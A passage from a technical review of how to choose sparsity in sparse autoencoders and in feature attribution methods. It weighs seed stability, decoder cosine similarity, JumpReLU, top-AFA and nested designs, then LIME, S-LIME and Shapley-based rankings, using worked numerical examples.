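By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was very close to the reference, so a researcher who tracked only reconstruction error might stop training long before the latents settled. More data does not entirely remove the problem, since Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

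Changing the loss can raise the share of latents that recur across training runs, but that share can be misleading. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M. The share of live latents that recurred in all three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, at values of $k$ from 40 to 320.

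The penalty also killed about 90% of the latents. At $k = 40$, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived. If 35% of those recurred, about 600 latents did, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. The number of recurring latents therefore grew much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mostly by shrinking the dictionary, and that training a smaller one from the start might give similar latents, but they did not test this.

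Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of their latents had a decoder match of 0.7 or more. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents in the same layer of the same model had matches in both other runs at $k = 64$, but the two teams used different dictionary sizes and training settings. A figure such as "60% stable" is therefore hard to interpret without the full training setup.

### Unstable latents and shared subspaces

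A latent that does not reappear in another training run may still belong to a region of activation space that every autoencoder covers, such as the plane in which the days of the week form a circle.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents had an effective rank (roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions fills) of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for an equally large set of stable latents. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also described other runs' unstable latents almost as well as those runs' own main directions did.

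To check that shared subspaces could produce unstable latents, they built synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, and the autoencoders used the correct $k$ of 8. The 80 ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The latents learned for the plane still spanned much more similar subspaces across runs than expected by chance.

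The synthetic result probably involves more than rotation within the plane. If four latents were evenly spaced around a plane, every direction in it would be within 45 degrees of one of them, giving a cosine of at least 0.71, which would count as a match. So if the autoencoders had only spread 20 latents around the plane at different angles, nearly all of them would have reappeared. A probability of 0.25 suggests that many of the latents also pointed partly out of the plane, mixing in other features.

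Lim and colleagues report evidence that fits the subspace explanation less well. They found that a randomly chosen stable latent had closer neighbours in its own dictionary than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82% of the time. If unstable latents come from crowded regions where many directions are equally good, latents with close neighbours should recur less often, not more.

Gerasimov and colleagues also checked whether crowded latents match by accident, because any direction in a dense region may have a latent within 46 degrees of it. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-closest latent in the other run had a correlation near zero. This is good evidence that the stable latents detect the same thing in each run. It doesn't show what the unstable ones are, and the researchers don't claim that shared subspaces explain all of them.

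When runs agree on a subspace but not on the latents within it, a report should describe the subspace. For weekdays, that means reporting the plane and the effects of moving or removing the activation within it, instead of naming a "Monday" latent from one run. The number of latents covering the plane then matters less, because another run may use a different number.

This only helps if the subspace is small. A region that fills 450 of 768 dimensions explains very little, and large subspaces overlap by chance. A random 450-dimensional subspace captures about 59% of the squared length of a typical vector in 768 dimensions. Researchers would have to split the unstable region into smaller reproducible parts before they could learn much from it about a particular behaviour.

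### Combining several runs

Another response to disagreement between runs is to combine the runs. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes "naive bagging", which averages the reconstructions of autoencoders with different initial weights. This reduces the part of the error that varies from run to run, but makes the explanation less sparse. Combining eight autoencoders with 64 active latents each gives an explanation with up to 512 active latents, some of them near-duplicates.

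Gerasimov and colleagues instead kept the dictionary at its original size. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, selected the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities and briefly trained the result. The new autoencoder explained almost the same amount of variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. On SAEBench, it did slightly better at classifying text with one latent and at producing predictable descriptions, but slightly worse on two tests that switch latents off to change a specific behaviour.

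Unstable latents seem to matter less individually. In the original GPT-2 autoencoders, they fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their descriptions were more often about spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro". Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

But discarding these latents could remove a dense signal spread across several of them, because each would look unimportant on its own. During the brief training of the pooled dictionary, some latents moved towards directions with lower reappearance probabilities. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that such directions help reconstruction and are not random artefacts.

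### Different seeds are not different samples

Reappearance probability resembles the selection probability in stability selection, but the bound on false selections does not apply to it, because that bound relies on halves of the data that share no observations. Autoencoders with different seeds usually train on the same data, so a chance pattern in the data can affect all of them.

The bound also needs a fixed list of candidate variables, some relevant and some not. An autoencoder has no such list because its latents can point in any direction, and nobody has defined an irrelevant direction in a way that would let them count the irrelevant latents.

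Lim and colleagues tested for chance matches by rotating one dictionary at random, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any real correspondence with the others. No latent then had a match above 0.7. Recurrence at this threshold therefore shows that something systematic produced the latent. The greater danger is that the cause was a quirk of the text or a bias in the training objective rather than a feature of the model.

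Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained all their autoencoders on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues say that the shared order probably makes latents easier to match, and that they do not know whether stability would hold if the order differed between runs.

Shared initial weights can also inflate agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same random seed. They warn that an earlier success in matching latents between layers probably depended on this. The same may be true of Ghosh and colleagues' study of training-data size. Two of their three example pairs of matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries. This would almost never happen by chance among thousands of latents, so the autoencoders probably had the same initial weights.

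*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* varies only the seed, on the grounds that resampling datasets of millions or billions of activations takes too much memory and storage. But training each autoencoder on a separate half of the text avoids much of that burden, because the activations can be used as the language model produces them. This would vary the sample, the order and the seed together, which is closer to what stability selection requires.

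Recurrence across training runs would not show that the latents are correct. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, an autoencoder trained on a random fraction of it approaches the same dictionary as one trained on all of it. The theorem assumes that the objective has only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents, and that training finds it. The theorem can hold even if that dictionary does not contain the model's own features.

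### Can stability choose k?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* for using consistency to choose $k$. They pair the latents of two runs and average the cosine similarities, rather than counting matches above a threshold. They argue that this average should peak at the right $k$. If $k$ is too low, an autoencoder has to merge or omit features, and if it is too high, several near-duplicate latents can serve the same function.

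The theoretical argument uses the spark condition, which holds when no two different combinations of at most $k$ latents produce the same activation. If two dictionaries meet this condition and both reconstruct a suitable dataset perfectly, they must be the same except for the order and scale of their latents. The condition can hold only if activations have at least $2k$ dimensions. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so $k = 256$ is exactly at that limit, which may help explain why stability collapsed there.

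The theorem's conditions are far from those met in practice. Its guarantee covers a dataset of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ activations for a dictionary of $n$ latents, or about $10^{133}$ activations for 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 20. The theorem also requires perfect reconstruction, but real autoencoders leave part of the activation unexplained.

Song and colleagues varied $k$ on synthetic data with 40 features, of which eight were active at a time. The learned features matched the true ones best at $k = 8$, and the match worsened faster below 8 than above it. They recommend that researchers who are unsure of the right $k$ err high, by about 20% to 50%.

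The experiment only weakly supports choosing $k$ by consistency. Its main result measures how well the autoencoders recovered the true features, not how well the runs agreed, and a researcher can't observe the true features in a language model. The activations also had only eight dimensions. Any eight independent directions can reconstruct such an activation exactly, so the peak at 8 could reflect the number of dimensions rather than the number of active features.

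On language models, Song and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 20 to 640. Features from different TopK runs were most similar at $k = 20$ on Pythia-160M, with an average similarity of 0.82, and at $k = 80$ on Gemma-2-2B, with 0.79. The Pythia peak may be below 20, the lowest value tried. The Gemma result came from only two seeds, and JumpReLU autoencoders on the same layer had the most similar features at 40. Both Gemma values are well below the L0 of about 200 that other methods suggest for that model.

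Song and colleagues also found L1 autoencoders much less consistent than TopK autoencoders, the reverse of what Gerasimov and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose found. Many of the L1 latents in Song and colleagues' study rarely or never fired, and such latents lower the average consistency over the whole dictionary. The ranking of designs can therefore depend on how researchers treat inactive latents.

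### When the wrong answer is stable

Statisticians met the same problem when they used stability to choose the number of clusters in a dataset. In *Clustering stability*, von Luxburg (2010) describes data with three clusters, two close together and the third further away. An algorithm told to find two clusters will merge the close pair every time, so its answer is stable even though the number of clusters is wrong. If the three clusters were equally far apart, the algorithm would merge different pairs in different samples, and the instability would reveal the mistake.

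Stability across training runs can reveal the wrong sparsity only when several wrong solutions are about equally good. In Song and colleagues' synthetic data, features were active in random combinations, so different mixtures of them tend to work about equally well for an autoencoder. Features in language are correlated, which can make one mixture better than the rest.

The earlier example, in which $f_2$ fires only alongside $f_1$, shows how choosing $k$ by consistency could mislead a researcher. With one latent allowed per input, every successful run will learn the wrong dictionary of $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$, so the average similarity between runs is 1. With two allowed, some runs may learn the correct dictionary and others $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 - f_2$, and the similarity between those two dictionaries is 0.71. The researcher would therefore favour $k = 1$, even though only $k = 2$ can produce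 the correct dictionary.

The cosine similarity between $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_2$ is also 0.71, so under the usual threshold, a "dog plus labrador" latent in one run would count as a match for a pure "labrador" latent in another.

Larger dictionaries may behave the same way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a low L0 drives training away from the correct dictionary "regardless of initialization", and a new seed changes only the initialization.

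Stability also tends to favour small dictionaries. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an autoencoder with 15 latents, trained to sort sentences of step-by-step reasoning into types. Across five seeds, 93.3% of latents matched on average. This supports the 15 categories as a repeatable summary, but it does not show that the model has only 15 features.

Von Luxburg notes that instability rises with the number of clusters even when the data contain none. Some researchers therefore divide the instability by its value on scrambled data without clusters. A similar correction for autoencoders would compare each $k$ with a suitable control, such as a network with random weights. This could remove a general preference for low $k$, but a mixture caused by real correlations would still look stable.

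Song and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They advise treating high consistency with poor reconstruction as a sign that $k$ may be too low, and low consistency with good reconstruction as a sign that it may be too high. This is more sensible than maximising consistency alone, but someone still has to decide how good the reconstruction should be. At low L0, mixing features also improves the reconstruction, so this mistake can make both measures look better.

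Mourer (2020), in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, proposes that a good cluster should not only be stable but also not split consistently into the same smaller groups. For an autoencoder, a researcher could check whether the activations behind one recurring latent separate into the same parts each time. A latent for "dog plus labrador" might recur across training runs and still fail this second test.

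## Can a trained autoencoder or its usefulness reveal the right L0?

If every training run learns the same mixture, comparing runs will not expose it, but the mixture may leave traces within a single dictionary. When L0 is too low, many latents pick up part of the same feature, which makes their directions more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with decoder pairwise cosine similarity, the average absolute cosine between the directions of all pairs of latents. For a dictionary of $h$ latents with directions $w_1, \dots, w_h$, it is

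$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(w_i, w_j) \rvert$$

They train autoencoders at many values of L0 and look for the value where this average is lowest. They then check whether autoencoders near that L0 are also the most useful, as measured by how well a few latents can classify text.

### Why mixing makes latents more alike

Suppose that the true features $f_i$ are perpendicular, and that each latent combines its own feature with an amount $\gamma_i$ of a shared feature $g$:

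$$w_i = \sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\; f_i + \gamma_i\, g$$

The cosine between latents $i$ and $j$ is then $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. It is zero for every pair if there is no mixing, and 0.04 if every latent has $\gamma = 0.2$. The absolute value matters because some latents contain a negative amount of the shared feature, and their negative cosines would otherwise cancel the positive ones.

In the synthetic data with 50 features, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. With only 25 latents, it was lowest near 7.6, the best L0 for that width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which made them overlap slightly, the minimum stayed at roughly 11.

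Mixing is harder to see in a language model, where the average absolute cosine would not be zero even for a perfect dictionary. For random directions in Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions, it is about 0.017. If every latent also contained the same feature with a $\gamma$ of 0.2, the average would rise to about 0.040. With a $\gamma$ of 0.1 it would stay below 0.019, so mild mixing throughout the dictionary could go almost unnoticed.

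The average also barely changes when latents mix in small groups. Suppose each of 32,768 latents had one partner at a cosine of 0.71, the cosine between "dog plus labrador" and "labrador". Every latent would be affected, but the average would rise by only about 0.00002, because each latent's other 32,766 pairs would stay the same.

When L0 is too high, the wrong latents can be perpendicular to each other. In the earlier two-feature example, an autoencoder could learn $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 - f_2$, which have a cosine of zero, as the correct pair does. In the 50-feature data, the average cosine did rise when L0 went above 11, but the two-feature example shows that too high an L0 doesn't always raise it.

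### The sweeps on Gemma and Llama

For their main tests on language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens. They used one layer of Gemma-2-2b and one of Meta's Llama-3.2-1b, with three training runs at each L0. They then ran a sparse probing benchmark of over 100 classification tasks, in which a simple classifier may use only a few latents, such as 16. The classifier's F1 score combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds).

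A second set of autoencoders, trained on a billion tokens, compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU at a later layer of Gemma:

| Model and layer | Design | Cosine similarity | Best probing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1b, layer 7 | BatchTopK | Clear minimum, with a bend near 200 | Near 200 |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 5 | BatchTopK | Bend near 200, then a long, shallow stretch | Near 200 |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 12 | BatchTopK | Lowest around 200 | Near the bend |
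| Gemma-2-2b, layer 12 | JumpReLU | Lowest around 250–300 | Near the bend, with a smaller decline at high L0 |

The bend is the point where the cosine similarity starts to rise sharply as L0 falls. Its agreement with the probing scores is the best evidence for an L0 near 200, because the two measures have little in common, since cosine similarity is calculated without labels and the probing score doesn't use the angles between latents.

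But in theory, the minimum marks the right L0, not the bend. At layer 5 of Gemma, the minimum lies somewhere in the shallow stretch, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rely on the bend instead. The bend also matched the best probing scores at layer 12, which makes a coincidence less likely, but finding a bend by eye requires some judgement.

They consider cosine similarity more reliable for ruling out a clearly wrong L0, especially one that is too low, than for finding an exact value. Its agreement with probing is imperfect, particularly at high L0, so they recommend using both where possible. They think it is most valuable for models of biology or chemistry, where researchers may have no labelled tasks to probe with.

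The two designs at layer 12 also have different minima, although they explain the same activations. An L0 of 200 therefore depends on the autoencoder's design and is not simply a count of the features in Gemma. The synthetic results suggest that it also depends on the width of the dictionary.

A single L0 can also be too high for some latents and too low for others. To look for this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected layer 12 activations onto the latents' directions. A latent that mixes many features should project noticeably on many unrelated inputs, so a wide spread around zero suggests mixing. The spread was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but a separate group of very large projections appeared. They suspect that some latents were cleaner at this L0 while others had started to mix features.

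Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b needs an L0 of 200 to 250, but they found that most public autoencoders listed in both Neuronpedia and SAELens, two widely used collections, had an L0 below 100. This is a good reason to check a public autoencoder before trusting its latents. It doesn't show that each one is too sparse, because the right L0 may be lower for a narrower dictionary or another model.

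Sparse probing also has limits as a way to choose L0. A classifier with 16 latents can recombine a concept that the autoencoder has split into 16 pieces, so it can score highly without one latent per concept. The best L0 might also change if the classifier used one latent or a hundred. Labelled concepts are easiest to read from a few latents at the peak near 200, but the number of active latents there may not match the number of active features.

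### What if the true features overlap?

The argument for choosing the lowest average cosine similarity assumes that the true features are at least nearly perpendicular. If the features share a component, the correct dictionary may not have the lowest average similarity.

Suppose a model represents "dog" and "cat" by directions 60 degrees apart, because both contain a common "animal" component, and each input contains only one of them. The correct dictionary has two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.5 and uses one at a time. An autoencoder allowed two active latents could learn three perpendicular latents, one for the "animal" component, one for what is specific to dogs, and one for what is specific to cats. It would reconstruct every input perfectly, and the average cosine similarity between its latents would be zero. A researcher who chose the L0 with the lowest average cosine similarity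 would therefore pick 2, although the correct L0 is 1.

Overlaps among a few features should do little harm. For example, the directions for neighbouring weekdays overlap, but seven latents out of 32,768 hardly affect the average. A component that thousands of features share is more dangerous.

The synthetic tests don't cover that case. The features squeezed into 40 dimensions overlapped only slightly. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a much larger dataset, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Its features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature fires only when its parent does. But their directions are essentially random, so a "labrador" feature would be no closer to "dog" than to any other feature. The paper also does not test the cosine measure on this dataset.

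A trained dictionary can't show how much the model's features overlap, because its latents can overlap either when the features themselves do or when the latents mix features. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on how much directions need to overlap to fit into a space, which is a cosine of about 0.5 for 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions. It reports that published autoencoders often contain latents that overlap more than this, and concludes that these dictionaries can be highly unreliable. That may be right, but a model that represents related concepts in similar directions would produce the same pattern.

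### Other criteria favour other values

Even when researchers know the true features, the best L0 depends on which mistakes matter to them. The features in *SynthSAEBench* have a true L0 of 34. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45 and tested each latent as a detector of its closest feature. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision. Someone building an alarm that must not miss anything would therefore want a higher L0 than someone naming latents from the inputs they fire on.

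They consider 25 a good setting for most designs. This is below 34, which makes sense because 4,096 latents cannot cover 16,384 features. But even the best L0 reached an F1 score of only about 0.88 at detection, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained directly on the activations with the true labels.

Studies of image models support much lower values than 200. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared latents with concepts that people had labelled in photographs. One dataset had 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped breast, and the other had 80 kinds of everyday object. The TopK autoencoders had 1,024 latents and were trained on CLIP embeddings, each a list of numbers that summarises a whole image. The tests used $k$ values of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128.

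The score for each concept measured how well the best set of up to three latents together fired on the right images, minus the score of an untrained autoencoder. For birds, the match was best at an L0 of 16 and 32 and fell sharply above 32. For everyday objects, it was about equally good from 8 to 32 and fell above that range.

A match of this kind could come from concepts that merely occur together, so Klotz and colleagues also edited photographs to change one thing at a time, such as giving a bird a spotted breast instead of a plain one or removing an umbrella from a street scene. They then checked whether the matching latents switched on or off. On the edited scenes, $k = 32$ did best. On the edited birds, scores were highest at low $k$, then fell and partly recovered at high $k$, but they also depended on how the latents had been matched to concepts. Overall, they recommend a $k$ of 16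 to 32.

The labels may have influenced this result. A bird photograph has 32 labelled attributes on average, so an autoencoder with about 32 active latents can match them one for one. If the annotators had used a list of 1,000 attributes, the best $k$ might have been higher, even with the same CLIP embeddings.

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 latents on embeddings from three image models. They measured monosemanticity, which is how similar the images that most activate a latent are to one another. They also measured class purity, the share of the images activating a latent that belong to its most common class. These are the results for ordinary TopK autoencoders on CLIP embeddings of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

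| $k$ | Explained variance | Monosemanticity | Class purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.775 | 0.498 | 0.220 |
| 64 | 0.824 | 0.464 | 0.150 |
| 128 | 0.873 | 0.424 | 0.103 |

Both interpretability scores were highest at $k = 32$, the lowest value tested, so the peak could be at a lower $k$. Class purity also tends to favour a low $k$, however well the latents match CLIP's features. At $k = 32$, the average latent fires on 0.39% of images, while each class makes up about 0.1%, so a latent that fires this often can have a purity of at most about a quarter. At $k = 128$, the limit for an average latent is about a sixteenth.

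These image results don't contradict the value of 200 for Gemma, because too much differs between the studies. An image embedding summarises a whole picture, while a Gemma activation belongs to one token in its context. The image studies used TopK, and the main language-model sweeps used BatchTopK. One study judged latents by labelled attributes, another by the similarity of images, and another by text classification. The image autoencoder is also denser relative to its dictionary width, since a $k$ of 32 out of 1,024 latents is about 3%, while 200 out of 32,768 is only 0.6%.

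Song and colleagues found lower values, 40 and 80, for Gemma itself. These are harder to dismiss, although choosing $k$ by agreement between training runs tends to favour low values anyway.

### Letting each latent have its own threshold

If no single L0 suits every latent, a more flexible design may make the choice matter less. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, settled near the true L0 on the 50-feature synthetic data over a wide range of penalties.

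One possible reason is that synthetic features are either clearly present or clearly absent. Any threshold in the gap between the two gives the same L0, so the penalty can change a lot without changing L0. Features in a language model may have no such gap, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report this behaviour only for synthetic data.

It did not stop the same researchers from reaching other L0 values in *SynthSAEBench*, where they used a somewhat different training recipe to train JumpReLU autoencoders at L0 values from 15 to 45. They used a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until L0 reaches a target. With the controller, researchers don't have to search for the right penalty, but they still have to supply the target.

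On Gemma, JumpReLU's probing scores fell much less than BatchTopK's at high L0. JumpReLU's thresholds also varied more between latents as L0 rose, which is consistent with different latents needing different cutoffs. Setting L0 too high therefore seems to do less harm with JumpReLU, but researchers still have to choose the sparsity penalty.

### Choosing the number of latents for each input

Lee and colleagues propose top-AFA, a method that chooses the number of active latents separately for each input. If the latents are perpendicular and have length one, Pythagoras's theorem implies that the squared length of an activation equals the sum of their squared strengths. For example, an activation of length 5 could contain two latents with strengths 4 and 3, since 16 + 9 = 25. Top-AFA adds latents from strongest to weakest and stops where the sum is closest to the activation's squared length.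 An extra term in the training loss encourages the sum to match the squared length.

Like the cosine measure, this method depends on latents being nearly perpendicular. If two latents have a cosine of 0.5 and each has a strength of 1, the activation's squared length is 3, but their squared strengths sum to only 2. Top-AFA could then add a third latent that does not belong.

Researchers no longer set $k$, but they do set the weight of the extra loss term, and it has a large effect on L0. These are the results for layer 6 of GPT-2, with 12,288 latents:

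| Weight of the extra term | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 315 | 0.132 |
| 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.029 |
| 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.00016 |
| 1/16 | 2,344 | 0.00019 |

Lee and colleagues favour a weight of 1/32, at which the number of active latents is more than twice the activation's 768 dimensions. BatchTopK had the same error with 1,024 active latents. At the sparsest setting, the error was about five times that of TopK with 256 active latents. At layers 7 and 8, even the smallest weight left more than 1,500 latents active. Near-perfect reconstruction with so many latents is not evidence that the method has found the right number.

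### Training one autoencoder for several settings

The Matryoshka autoencoders in *SynthSAEBench* had to reconstruct each activation separately from their first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, and from all 4,096. This encourages the earliest latents to represent common, general features. They had the best detection scores and the directions closest to the true features, despite poor reconstruction. At low L0 they did worse, apparently because many latents almost never fired. With nesting, researchers don't have to commit to a single dictionary width, but they still have to choose L0 and the sizes of the nested parts.

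HierarchicalTopK instead varies the number of active latents, $k$. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) describes training a single autoencoder to work at every $k$ up to a maximum $K$. A reader can then look at the five or the fifty strongest latents without switching dictionaries.

This approach still requires choosing $K$, and it may also have the problems of a low L0. An autoencoder trained at every $k$ is also trained at values that are too low, so training probably still favors mixing features to some extent, even if $K$ is right.

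Jacquier and colleagues keep a fixed $k$ but try to make its exact value matter less. Before the autoencoder selects the top $k$ latents, they penalise the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert a \rVert_1}{\lVert a \rVert_2}$$

where $a$ holds the latents' values. If $n$ latents are equally strong, the ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, so a lower ratio means that fewer latents carry most of the activation. The penalty made reconstruction less sensitive to using a different $k$ after training. Researchers still have to choose the training $k$ and the strength of the penalty. Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength that most improved monosemanticity without making reconstruction worse.

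### Searching for L0 during training

Training a separate autoencoder at every L0 takes a lot of compute, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find the lowest cosine similarity within a single run. The search starts with L0 too high, because an autoencoder that spends time at a low L0 may never recover. Every 100 training steps, it changes L0 slightly, checks whether the cosine similarity has risen or fallen, and uses the estimated slope to choose the next change.

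The search has to cross the flat part of the curve and stop before the jump. This is difficult because the cosine similarity is noisy and responds to a change in L0 only after many steps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore add a small bias meant to keep L0 moving down, but the formula they print would push L0 up in an ordinary minimisation.

The search worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. Its speed and risk of overshooting depended on the starting L0, the size of the bias, the learning rate, and the smallest and largest steps allowed. A researcher would therefore have to choose five settings instead of one. Even a well-tuned search could stop at the wrong L0 if the model's features share a common component.

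## How many inputs should a feature attribution name?

Someone explaining a single prediction has to decide how many inputs to name. Papers on the subject usually call these inputs "features", meaning words, pixels or table columns rather than properties that the model represents. LIME, one of the most popular methods, needs the number in advance.

### How LIME picks K inputs

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain a text classifier's prediction in five steps:

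1. Describe the text $x$ as a list of words that can be present or absent.
2. Make many altered copies by deleting random words, varying how many.
3. Run the model $f$ on every copy $z$.
4. Give each copy a weight $\pi(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original text. Copies close to the original count most, and the kernel width $\sigma$ decides how quickly the weight falls with distance.
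5. Fit a linear model with at most $K$ nonzero coefficients $w$ by minimising

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

Here $z'$ records which words are present in the copy. Finding the best $K$ words exactly is too slow, so Ribeiro and colleagues follow the lasso path until $K$ words have entered, then refit those words without a penalty. The refit undoes the lasso's shrinkage but can't add a word that the path didn't select.

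"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, limits each text explanation to $K$ words. It uses a constant $K$ and leaves other values to future work, though it suggests that $K$ could be as large as the user can handle. $K$ is therefore set to suit the reader and does not estimate how many words the model used.

When inputs are correlated, a small $K$ can make the choice between them arbitrary. Suppose a lender's risk score is 3 × debt + 1.1 × late payments + 0.9 × overdrafts, with all three inputs on a standard scale. Late payments and overdrafts have a correlation of 0.9, and debt is uncorrelated with both. With $K = 2$, the lasso selects debt first, then whichever of the other two has the higher covariance with the score: 1.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.91 for late payments and 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 1.89 for overdrafts. With 1,000 equally weighted samples, noise reverses that order in about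 a quarter of runs. The selected input gets a coefficient of about 1.9, which includes most of the omitted input's effect.

This happens only if the samples preserve the correlation. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, point out that LIME samples each column of a table independently. LIME would then name late payments in more than 99% of runs, with a coefficient of 1.1, and leave out overdrafts even though the model relies on them almost as much. Many of the samples would also describe unlikely borrowers, with frequent overdrafts and no late payments.

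### Scores for every input

Other methods score every input and leave the reader to choose a cut-off. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average change in the prediction when the model gains access to input $j$. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a formula equivalent to

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \not\ni j} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

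where $d$ is the number of inputs and $v(S)$ is the prediction when the model has only the inputs in $S$. In practice, random values from the data usually stand in for the missing inputs. The number of subsets doubles with every input, so software estimates the values from a random sample of subsets.

Integrated gradients use slopes instead. Starting from a baseline $x^0$, such as a black image, one changes the input gradually to $x$ and adds up the slope for each part along the way:

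$$\phi_j = (x_j - x^0_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x^0 + a(x - x^0)\bigr)\,da$$

For both methods, the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction, so one can calculate how much a short list leaves out.

Suppose a classifier adds up contributions from 200 words. Five contribute 0.2 each and the other 195 contribute 0.02 each, for a total of 1 + 3.9 = 4.9. Both methods recover these contributions exactly if the baseline is a text with no words. A list of the top five words covers only about 20% of the total, though it looks convincing because each word on it contributes ten times as much as any other word.

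The attribution method also affects how concentrated the scores look. *DMDIntel* (2026) compares several methods on the same sentences and models. SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and integrated gradients concentrated the credit on a few words, while two other methods spread it over more. A short list from one method is therefore weak evidence that the model used few words.

### Setting the sampling by stability

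LIME samples at random, so it can list different inputs on different runs even when the model and the case being explained stay the same. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, illustrate this with the outcome $x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.7x_3$, using independent inputs and no noise. With 1,000 samples, $x_3$ entered the lasso path before $x_2$ in roughly 20% of runs. If each explanation named two inputs ($K = 2$), about one in five would name the wrong second input.

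S-LIME adds a test at each step of the path. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ measure how closely the two leading candidates track what remains unexplained. The method accepts the leader only if

$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\hat s^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat s^2$ is the estimated variance of the difference for one sample, $n$ is the number of samples and $Z_\alpha$ sets the confidence level. The factor of 2 allows for noise in both the current run and a repeat. If the test fails, S-LIME estimates how many samples would settle the matter, generates them and starts again, up to a maximum.

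Zhou and colleagues explained one prediction about a breast tumour and one about sepsis 20 times each. They measured agreement by the Jaccard index, the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on either:

| Length of list | Tumour, LIME | Tumour, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
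| 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The sepsis model had 600 inputs (25 measurements over 24 hours), and two ordinary LIME lists of five inputs typically had about two in common. S-LIME removed most of this instability by using up to 100,000 samples instead of 1,000. But the number of inputs listed, $K$, is still set in advance, and a repeatable list of five can omit most of what the model used. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few inputs may not suit a network of this kind.

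Goldwasser and Hooker come closer to choosing $K$. One of their procedures works down a ranking of Shapley values and stops at the first input it can't confidently place above all the inputs below it. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, it typically verified the top rank at a 5% error rate and the top two at 20%. In over a quarter of cases, it could not verify even the top input at 5%.

The number of verified ranks is a sensible limit on what to claim about the order, but it depends on the computing budget, because more samples would separate closer scores. In the 200-word example, enough samples would confirm the top five as a set, but no number of samples could rank the other 195, because they are tied.

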